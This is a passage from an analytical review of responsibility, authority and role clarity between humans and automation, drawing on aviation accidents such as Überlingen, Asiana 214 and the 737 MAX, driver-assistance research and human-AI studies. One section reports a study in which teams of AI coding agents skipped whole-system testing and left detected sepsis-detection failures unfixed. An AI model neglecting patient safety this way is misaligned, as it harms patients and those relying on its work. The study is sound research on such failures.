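Douer and Meyer describe another measure that handles this case better, though they reject it for their purpose. A person's score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. An operator whose veto alone prevents the explosion scores 1, because no change is needed. But this measure applies to a single known event after the fact and doesn't include probabilities, so a designer can't use it to predict how much influence an operator will have.

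Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable the decision was. In their example, a machine raises an alarm, and on that evidence alone the chance of a real problem is 72 per cent. The person's own observations alone would put the chance at 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent, much closer to the person's estimate than to the machine's, so the person contributed 79 per cent of the information. The person overrules the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. The decision was still fully reasonable, because it had the better expected result given what the person knew.

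This is a fairer way to judge an accident than asking whether the machine was right. However, an investigator must reconstruct what the person saw and how reliable that information was, which may be impossible months later. The measure of reasonableness also depends on the units used for the costs. One of the examples rates a slightly inferior choice at 78 per cent, but the same choice would get about 9 per cent if the units were a tenth of the size, making every cost figure ten times as large. Neither measure includes how much harm a good veto prevented.

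None of these scores accounts for time. A supervisor with half a second to stop a robot arm could get the same predicted score as one with a minute, if both had the same information. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) belongs to a different line of research, which measures causal responsibility by how much those sharing a space, such as road users, reduce the actions open to each other. This is closer to the idea of room for action, although the research deals with movement through space rather than alarms and approvals.

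The original score also assumes that the statistical patterns of the machine, the person and the mix of cases stay the same over time. That assumption fails when an operator is learning, tiring or losing skill. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes. If an operator's score falls year after year, the cause might be growing trust, fading skill or a better machine, and a manager would need other evidence to know which.

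### Counting mismatches in an aircraft

Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh, specialists in aviation and human factors, start from the list of tasks instead of the decisions. They count the functions that the machine performs while the pilot remains responsible for the result. Each mismatch creates extra work because the pilot has to check what the machine is doing. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report of a project for NASA that ended in 2010, sets out the method and applies it to simulated flights into Los Angeles.

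The simulation compared four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the automation of a large airliner. In the most automated arrangement, the automation performed three functions for which the pilot was responsible: following the planned descent, keeping track of waypoints, and receiving instructions from air traffic control. There were therefore three mismatches between who was responsible for a function and who performed it. In the second arrangement, the pilot received the instructions, which left two mismatches. In the third, the pilot also handled the descent, which left one. In the mostly manual arrangement, the pilot kept track of waypoints as well, which left none.

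These counts depend on a debatable choice. The automation also controlled heading, airspeed and vertical speed in all four arrangements, and the researchers treated it as responsible for those functions too, assuming it had been certified for them. If only people can be responsible, as Flemisch and colleagues hold, and the pilot keeps that responsibility, the counts become six, five, four and three. The order of the arrangements stays the same, but the mostly manual one is no longer free of mismatches.

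Over 360 simulated flights, the arrangements with more mismatches required more monitoring. The simulated pilot skipped this extra monitoring when it reacted only to whatever was most noticeable, and did less of it when it reached its limit on simultaneous tasks. The researchers had programmed the pilot to treat most monitoring as less urgent than other work, so this result follows from that assumption and doesn't show that real pilots behave this way. If they did, it would be worrying, because they would stop checking the automation at the busiest moments.

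Fewer mismatches did not always improve the flying. When air traffic control ordered the descent late, the two more manual arrangements broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions because the pilot could set a steeper descent directly. In an unexpected tailwind, the two more automated arrangements did better because the automation adjusted the flight path continuously. A designer might reasonably accept a mismatch to get that performance, provided the pilot has the time and displays to do the checking.

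The mismatch count and the ResQu score can give conflicting results for the same job. At the dairy, the operator both presses the flushing button and answers for the result, so flushing a tank involves no mismatch. But the ResQu score of zero shows that the operator never has a good reason to depart from the alert, a problem the count misses. For a pilot supervising reliable automation, a ResQu score near zero may only mean that nothing has gone wrong, while the mismatch count shows each function that the pilot has to check.

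A designer can count mismatches from a task list before building anything, and use the count to decide where the person needs more information, more time or less responsibility. The ResQu score requires either records of past decisions or good estimates of how accurate the person and the machine are. It is most useful for finding an approval step that changes almost nothing. The designer could then give the person an independent source of information, or automate the step and stop holding the person responsible for it. To choose between these options, the designer also needs to know whether results got better or worse when the person departed from the machine, which neither the mismatch count nor the ResQu score measures.

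## What goes wrong when the division of roles is unclear

A task list can give every function an owner and still leave the people doing the work unsure who has what. That uncertainty can produce four different faults:

- Gap: nobody does a task, usually because everyone involved thinks it belongs to someone else.
- Overlap: two controllers, human or machine, give conflicting orders about the same thing, and whoever receives them has no agreed way to choose.
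- Unnoticed change of mode: the machine starts behaving differently while the person goes on acting as if it hadn't.
- False belief about coverage: the person expects the machine to deal with a situation it cannot handle.

Flemisch and colleagues call a gap a control deficit and an overlap a control surplus. An unnoticed mode change and a false belief about what a mode does both leave the person waiting for something the machine isn't going to do, but they need different fixes. A clearer display can show which mode the machine is in. It won't help someone who reads the mode correctly and is wrong about what it does.

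Two air accidents, in 2002 and 2013, contain all four faults.

### Two sets of orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes what happened.

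Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles, in airspace managed from Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that picks up signals from nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. If two aircraft with TCAS are on course to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the system is designed for them to start within five seconds.

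| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | As the controller finishes speaking, TCAS issues a climb advisory in the Tupolev and a descend advisory in the Boeing. Both aircraft start to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
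| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues an advisory to the Boeing crew to descend faster, and the captain does so. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. The controller does not take in the message. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues an advisory to the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The Tupolev keeps descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev crew noticed the conflict between the two orders. The copilot, who had no official duty on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor, who was supervising the pilot at the controls, replied, "He [the controller] is guiding us down." The controller's second call then cut the discussion short. The version of TCAS on board could reverse its advisories when one crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two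 were descending together with less than that between them.

The crew's documents did not settle whether a controller's instruction or a TCAS advisory took priority. The Tupolev's flight manual listed following controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow an advisory that went against a controller's clearance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation rules, left pilots free to use their best judgement in one document. Its warning against contrary manoeuvres was in another document, which dealt mainly with technical specifications.

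The Boeing crew had much clearer instructions never to manoeuvre against an advisory. Both of its pilots had also practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, which none of the Tupolev crew had done. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), investigators concluded that each crew was following the procedures it had learned. This is only half true of the Tupolev crew, who broke the ban on manoeuvring against an advisory, though they could not have obeyed both the ban and the controller.

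The BFU argued that TCAS has to take priority because it issues advisories only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed and there is no time left to discuss them. The pilots could see the other aircraft's lights, but they could not judge its height or path on a dark night, so they could not have decided what to do by looking out of the window either.

In October 2002 the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In March 2003 ICAO's council adopted stronger rules on following advisories and never manoeuvring against them. The rules took effect on 27 November that year. A version of TCAS published in 2008 could also reverse its advisories in more situations.

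A similar conflict had occurred before Überlingen, in January 2001, when a controller in Tokyo mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own advisory. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. The FAA notes that Japanese recommendations to ICAO about always following advisories came out just weeks after Überlingen. Two such cases in 18 months, with different airlines and controllers, make it hard to attribute the Überlingen collision to one confusing manual.

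The Überlingen collision is strong evidence that an unclear order of priority can cause deaths, because the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's failure was of a different kind. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies, and a late Airbus approaching another airport took up most of his attention. He told the Tupolev to descend a minute after 21:33:49, the latest time that would have kept the two aircraft properly separated.

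The controller was clearly responsible for all the traffic in Zurich's airspace, but he lacked the ability to carry out that duty. This half of the accident is therefore a case for matching responsibility to ability rather than for clearer roles. He also wrongly believed that the visual alert that normally warned of such conflicts was working. Maintenance work had disabled it, but the written notices about the work had not explained this, and nothing on his screen showed it.

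### Losing track of the mode

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response to the same action depends on the mode. Attributing it only to the human or only to the machine therefore leaves out part of the explanation.

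Research on the problem grew out of airliner cockpits where computers had taken over much of the flying. For a NASA project, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined pilots' experiences with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing. One of the resulting papers takes its title from a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Sarter and Woods were concerned that more capable and independent machines had created new kinds of mode error. Designers kept adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them. Pilots describing incidents also asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", and one complained that changes could creep in unless you stared at the display.

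*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, another study for NASA, traces these problems to mistaking the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and being unable to predict what it will do. Reading the display correctly can prevent only the first, so a pilot who knows the current mode can still be surprised by what the machine does.

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 shows how a pilot can change the mode by accident. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). A captain who was new to the 777 was flying while an instructor monitored and a third pilot observed.

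The aircraft was too high, and the captain flying it wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and he had apparently forgotten. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which had been controlling the speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The change appeared on the display for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

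The crew also lost a second chance to recover, by accident. The instructor loosely followed an informal company practice of switching off both flight directors, the displays that guide the pilots' steering, and then turning one back on, but the two switches were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed modes and held the correct speed of 137 knots. It is hard to see how a busy crew could have worked this out during an approach.

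### What the Asiana crew believed

Noticing the word HOLD might not have been enough. William Bramble and Roger Cox, who led the investigation's work on human performance, described the captain's reasoning at a conference covered by Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation. The captain thought that the autothrottle would resume control of the speed after he had overridden it, and that it would always prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly. The 777 did have low-speed protection, but it did not work in HOLD.

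The feature was available even when the autothrottle was completely off, but not in HOLD. According to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox said that if it had worked in HOLD, it would probably have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

The airline's instructors knew about the exception, and one told investigators that he had warned his students about it, including the captain who was flying. But Asiana did not change its manuals or raise the matter with Boeing. Bramble also cited a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown it in service for about three months. A single classroom warning therefore seems a weak defence against a false belief, particularly when the machine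 behaves as expected on nearly every flight. Drivers can form similar beliefs about what adaptive cruise control will brake for.

The belief also affected where the crew looked. People check a value less often when they think a machine is controlling it, and less still when they are busy with other tasks. The monitoring pilot took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the captain, who was flying, took at least 24.

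At 500 feet the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 it needed. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at that point, but nobody did. The pilots became aware of the low speed and height at about 200 feet, but started to climb away only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. Based on the pilots' recollections, the investigators thought each may have believed the other was responsible for starting the climb. Asiana's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority to start it. The training arrangement had blurred the pilots' roles further, because the instructor was initiating more actions than a monitoring pilot normally would and the captain flying was deferring to him.

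Besides unclear roles, the NTSB cited the crew's poor handling of the descent, weak monitoring, inadequate training and fatigue. Because the accident had so many causes, designers and managers have several places to intervene. The board asked for a simpler design, more manual flying, and a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was meant for cruising. It also recommended that the US regulator require Boeing to develop better training on the autothrottle's modes.

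### Handing over control

Whoever takes over from someone else needs to know which tasks are now theirs, what mode the machine is in, which settings are waiting to take effect, and what isn't working. The forgotten 3,000 feet at San Francisco was a setting waiting to take effect, and the disabled alert in Zurich was equipment that wasn't working.

Pilots use a fixed exchange to make clear who is flying. One offers control and keeps flying until the other accepts by saying "I have control". This prevents each pilot from thinking the other is flying, and prevents both from pulling on the controls at once.

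The Boeing crew at Überlingen had clearly settled who was flying. At 21:34:30 the copilot handed control to the captain to go to the lavatory, and the captain confirmed a second later. When the TCAS advisory came at 21:34:56, the copilot was out of his seat, but nobody had to work out who had control. The captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent in twelve. But the BFU thought it likely that neither pilot had noticed the Tupolev at the handover, when it was 13.6 nautical miles away. If so, the copilot could not have warned the captain about it when he handed over control.

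Handing over control is harder for a car's automation, because it needs evidence that the driver has accepted. The HAVEit project used force on the steering wheel or a pedal, which shows that the driver's hands or feet are back but not that the driver knows what is happening on the road. In Merat and Louw's simulator experiment, distracted drivers recovered less well than attentive ones. How soon a driver touches the controls doesn't measure how well the driver then steers, so a car that waits only for a touch may hand over to someone who isn't ready.

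Timings from the two accidents also suggest that people respond faster when they expect a problem. The Boeing captain had heard a traffic warning 14 seconds before the advisory and reacted to the advisory almost at once. The Asiana pilots had no timely alert and took far longer to notice the problem. With only two flights and very different tasks, these figures can't be used to estimate how much warning a driver needs.

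### Role clarity in teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use language models and tools to carry out tasks. They now often work in teams, and the same faults can appear between them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The teams included no people.

In one task, agents had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both goals, so the agents had to compromise. The job went either to a single agent or to a team in which a manager agent split it among eight coding agents. The researchers usually ran each arrangement about 30 times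 on each of five Claude models.

With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, to find that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did find it. Each agent tended to keep to its own module. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for the way bystanders may fail to help when others are present.

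They then checked statistically how much of the gap these three behaviours explained. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but only 4 points higher once testing, discovery and attempted repairs were taken into account, a reduction of 84 per cent. One weakness is that another AI model identified the behaviours from the transcripts, and it already had the result of each run. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but the result could still have influenced what it looked for.

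The attempted remedies are the most useful part for anyone dividing up work:

| Change to the team | Effect in the sepsis task |
| --- | --- |
| Agents review one another's work | Did not close the gap |
| Every agent is responsible for overall safety | Did not close the gap |
| Agents report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| Shared group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
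| One agent is the safety lead and may change any file | Worked well with three models, unevenly with two |
| Safety lead plus a written safety specification | Reliably matched single agents |

Making every agent responsible did not work, even though it left no formal gap in responsibility. Making one agent responsible worked much better, perhaps because that agent could not assume that another would act. This agent, the safety lead, also had permission to change any part of the software, so its authority matched its responsibility. The written specification hardly changed how often the agents tested the software or found problems, so it seems to have worked instead by making them more cautious in general.

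The results were less clear in two other tasks. In the second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In the third, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on an older model above the single agent's. All the models came from one company, and agents, unlike people, don't get tired or worry about being blamed. The experiments support naming one responsible agent in a team of AI agents, but they can't show how large the benefit would be in a team that includes people.

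### Roles that can move

One objection to firm role boundaries is that people who keep strictly to their own tasks will not deal with problems nobody planned for. The coding agents, for example, saw harm that they would have dealt with when working alone, but left it because it was outside their module.

The Überlingen collision is an example of a gap between human roles. A German controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft at 21:33:24, while Zurich still had time to give an ordinary instruction. He tried to phone Zurich but could not get through. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first. The BFU did not think he should have broken this rule. It was unclear whether either crew was listening on that frequency, and the BFU expected a third voice to cause confusion, which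 shows that crossing a role boundary to fill a gap can create an overlap.

Letting roles move works better, provided that everyone affected can see who holds them. The software team's safety lead could work on any module, and the others knew which agent held the role. This form of dynamic allocation shows that a division of roles can be clear without being fixed.

The difficult part is noticing that responsibility has moved. Under ICAO's rules, already in force in 2002, when a crew left its assigned height to follow a TCAS advisory, the controller stopped being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller became responsible again after the crew reported that it was returning to its clearance and the controller acknowledged the report. Under these rules, responsibility moved as soon as the Boeing started to descend. But the controller could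 learn of the descent only by radio, and the crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory, when he was busy with the Airbus and did not know that the Boeing was descending too.

Two pilots sitting side by side can hand over a role by speaking, but speech is too slow and too easily missed when the handover must happen within seconds between people in different places. In such cases, the rule for who takes over must be set in advance, and the handover must be signalled automatically. The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO develop a way for TCAS to send its advisories directly to the controller's screen.

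## Who should have the last word

The pilots at Überlingen could disregard TCAS's advice. Airliner designers have traditionally left the final decision to the crew, and the best-known argument for doing so is in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of design guidelines written at NASA.

### The case for human command

Billings assumes that pilots will go on bearing the ultimate responsibility for safety, and points out that US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to carry it out. The argument then runs in steps:

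- A person who is responsible for the flight must be in command of it.
- To command, the pilot must be involved, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that fly.
- To be involved, the pilot must be informed about what the aircraft and its automation are doing.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must therefore be predictable, since a pilot who doesn't know how it normally behaves can't tell when it has gone wrong.

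Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilot too, and that each must know what the other is trying to do.

A designer who skips one of the later steps leaves the pilot in command only in name. Billings cites automatic feathering, which turns the propeller blades of a failed engine edge-on to the air to reduce drag. Once armed, it acts without first alerting the pilot, and several accidents followed when it shut down working engines.

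The first step is the easiest to dispute. Even if responsibility and command belong together, a designer could equally give command to the machine and responsibility to its manufacturer. Billings therefore needs a separate reason to keep both with the pilot. His reason is that people are good at picking out signals from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and coping with failures that no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that crippled a DC-10 over Iowa in 1989. He made this claim about performance in 1991, and it could become false as machines improve.

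### When the person is too late

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that a machine should act without permission when a person cannot respond in time, so the person should not always be in command. Anti-lock brakes already work this way, and drivers normally cannot overrule them.

Inagaki's main example is automatic emergency braking. The system warns the driver when the car is about to hit something and brakes by itself if the driver responds too late. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9 per cent of the drivers had neither braked nor steered, so having the final say did not help them. The figure leaves out drivers who avoided a crash, so it doesn't show how often people fail to react in an emergency.

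Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, compared three designs in a computer simulation. Two cars travel at 100 km/h, the second under adaptive cruise control, and the first brakes too hard for the second car's ordinary automatic braking to match. In one setting, 5,000 runs produced these numbers of crashes:

| What the second car does | Gap of 80 metres | Gap of 50 metres |
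| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts the driver and leaves the braking to them | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alerts the driver, then brakes hard if there is no response in two seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alerts the driver and brakes hard at once | 0 | 0 |

The two-second wait corresponds to level 6 of the automation scale, at which the person has a limited time to object. At the speeds and braking rates in the simulation, a car that brakes hard at once needs a gap of about 27 metres to avoid a crash. If it waits two seconds, it needs about 51 metres, so a gap of 50 metres is just too short. A slightly longer gap would have prevented these crashes, but giving a person time to object can still use up the time in which acting would help.

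The numbers also depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated drivers. In this setting, the drivers became less attentive after every ten smooth slowdowns in a row, and in the worst state they did not react at all. False alarms would have counted against braking at once, but the simulation had none.

Drivers may also pay less attention if they expect the car to save them. Inagaki and colleagues report that, at 50 metres, drivers who lost attention more slowly and had only an alert crashed 19 times, far less often than the less attentive drivers with the delayed backup. For similar reasons, Japanese regulators at first allowed emergency braking to reduce the damage from a crash but not to prevent one. In 2011 a government task force rejected that restriction, reasoning that drivers rarely see the system work and that few would risk their lives to gain a few seconds of inattention.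 This is plausible, but it is an argument about drivers' motives, not a measurement of their behaviour.

Inagaki would let the machine overrule the human only in some situations. He analysed an engine-failure alarm during takeoff, assuming that both the alarm and the pilot could be wrong. Beyond a certain speed, an aircraft can no longer stop safely on the runway and has to take off. If the alarm comes well before the aircraft reaches that speed, the pilot should decide. If it comes so late that neither pilot nor machine could start braking in time, the machine should decide, because a pilot might still try to stop. Between these two cases, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

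Inagaki's group used a flight simulator to test a display that simply tells the pilot to go or abort. In theory, this information makes a pilot who stays in charge as good as the machine in the latest cases. Yet some pilots with full authority still ran off the runway, while none did when the computer could take over.

### Limits that yield and limits that don't

Automatic emergency braking acts when the driver has failed to brake. A machine can also block what a person is trying to do, and the two largest airliner makers have made different choices about whether to let it.

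Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777. The controls resist as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. Billings noted that engineers call both kinds "envelope protection", although "limitation" would describe the hard kind better. He also asked whether pilots who believe the aircraft protects them will become less careful.

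A hard limit protects against a pilot's panic or misjudgment. A pilot trying to clear a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without having to feel for the edge of a stall. A soft limit lets the pilot override the computer when it has the wrong data or when its designer did not foresee the situation.

Supporters of soft limits can point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell 32,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The captain recovered at 9,500 feet with a pull-out so violent that it bent the wings. A hard limit on load might have prevented that pull-out, although a hard limit on bank might also have prevented the dive. A stronger case for soft limits is a Lufthansa Airbus A321 on which ice jammed two sensors after it left Bilbao in 2014. The computers wrongly detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped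 the descent.

Hard limits can also stop working when pilots most need them. The crew of Air France Flight 447 could stall their Airbus because the loss of reliable airspeed data had switched off the limit that normally prevents a stall. Limits do not stop a crew from choosing the wrong mode, either. Billings thought a descent mode may have contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990.

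These cases show how each design can fail, but not which fails more often. Comparing the accident rates of Airbus and Boeing would not show that either, because the aircraft also differ in age, routes, airlines and pilot training. And when a limit prevents an accident, the event usually isn't counted.

Inagaki describes driving experiments that showed a similar trade-off. Hard protection prevented collisions, but some drivers would not accept a car that overrode them. Soft protection could fail when drivers misunderstood why the car was resisting and overrode it.

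### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX gave pilots a way to overrule its automation, but this did not save the crew who used it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

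In both accidents, software called MCAS forced the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS does this when the aircraft seems to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again about five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

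Few pilots had heard of MCAS before the Lion Air crash. Regulators then ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with it but did not require formal training, according to *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* in the trade magazine Aviation Week. Ethiopian Airlines sent out the information through an electronic document system. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, objected in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that the system gave the airline no way to check that pilots had read and understood the information.

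The sequence below comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and the French comments. The stabiliser was at 5.6 units for takeoff, and a lower setting pushes the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 05:38:44 | Just after takeoff, the left sensor fails. It soon reads 74.5 degrees, while the right one reads about 15. A false stall warning shakes the captain's controls. |
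| About 05:40 | MCAS acts for nine seconds and moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again. The captain reverses this second movement with the electric trim, which also moves the stabiliser, and the crew uses the cut-out switches. |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabiliser stays at about 2.3 units. |
| 05:43:21 | With the power back on, MCAS acts for about five seconds and moves the stabiliser to 1 unit. |
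| About 05:43:44 | The flight recorders stop. |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, as the third command shows. But they also disabled the electric trim, leaving the pilots only a wheel to turn by hand, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains. The captain had undone the second MCAS movement but not the first, so the switches left the stabiliser in a dangerous position. By then he was pulling on the control column with 80 pounds of force, and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots.

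The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on the stabiliser and the harder the trim wheel is to turn. The Independent, reporting on the preliminary findings, wrote that the pilots could not trim by hand at that speed and switched the power back on. This restored their electric trim but also MCAS.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the accident. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau attributed it to MCAS. The BEA accepted the role of MCAS but also blamed the crew for using too little electric trim and leaving the engines at takeoff thrust, which together made the wheel unmanageable. According to Aviation Week, the American investigators said that a crew properly following the existing procedures could have recovered.

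An earlier flight suggests that recovery was possible. Indonesian investigators found that the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew used the switches less than two minutes after the sensor failed, while the stall warning was running and the two sets of instruments showed different speeds. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience. The damaged sensor also prevented the automatic throttle from reducing thrust, though the pilots could have reduced it themselves.

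The Ethiopian pilots had formal authority over MCAS because they were permitted to switch it off and had switches for doing so. Usable authority also requires ability, including the time and physical means to make the aircraft safe after stopping the machine, since stopping it does not undo what it has already done.

Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time it detected a steep angle. It also limited MCAS so that pilots could always counter it by pulling on the control column, which gave them usable authority even if they did not use the switches.

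### Keeping the decision to fire

Even when an override works, a designer has to decide whether to keep a person's approval as a routine step. Hancock's *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, correct any warning lights and gauges that went out of range, and attack ground targets.

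The pilots always did the first two tasks themselves. In the manual condition, they also found each target, identified it, chose a weapon and fired. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the targets, and the pilots decided whether to fire. Under full automation, the computer also fired, and the pilots had to report afterwards how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

Pilots corrected the lights and gauges faster when they kept the decision to fire, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 under full automation. Hancock suggests that under full automation they had to keep watching the centre of the screen in case the computer fired wrongly, whereas with partial automation they could look elsewhere because they knew it would not fire without them. However, Hancock reports that pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation and least accurately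 in the manual condition. The average errors printed in the paper show the opposite, 1.19 for manual flight and 1.37 for automated flight, so this result is hard to rely on.

Hancock also expected full automation to feel more demanding, because the pilots would be responsible for shots they could not control. Their ratings of workload and mood showed no such difference. This may be because the sessions lasted only four to six minutes and the tasks were easy for experienced pilots, who made almost no mistakes.

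Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The experiment gives only modest support for this, because the benefit was half a second on a different task. The experiment also could not properly compare how well the pilots and the computer chose when to fire, which matters most for a weapon.

### Whether overruling the machine improves results

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations lost accuracy mainly on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on those that involved creating something.

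Combining people with the AI helped when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The same happened with the weaker quality inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment. To improve on a good machine, people have to overrule it mostly when it is wrong, and they often cannot tell when it is.

Later trials with language models gave mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage the patients in five written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using only conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so their judgement added no measurable improvement to its answers.

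Members of the public did much worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models but made the final decision themselves did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them. Some of the loss occurred because users left out important details, so the study does not isolate the effect of overruling good advice.

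Both trials used models well behind those of late 2026. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, better models will leave fewer decisions in which a person's override improves accuracy on average. But short experiments seldom include the rare failures that a person might catch.

### Better results and legitimate authority

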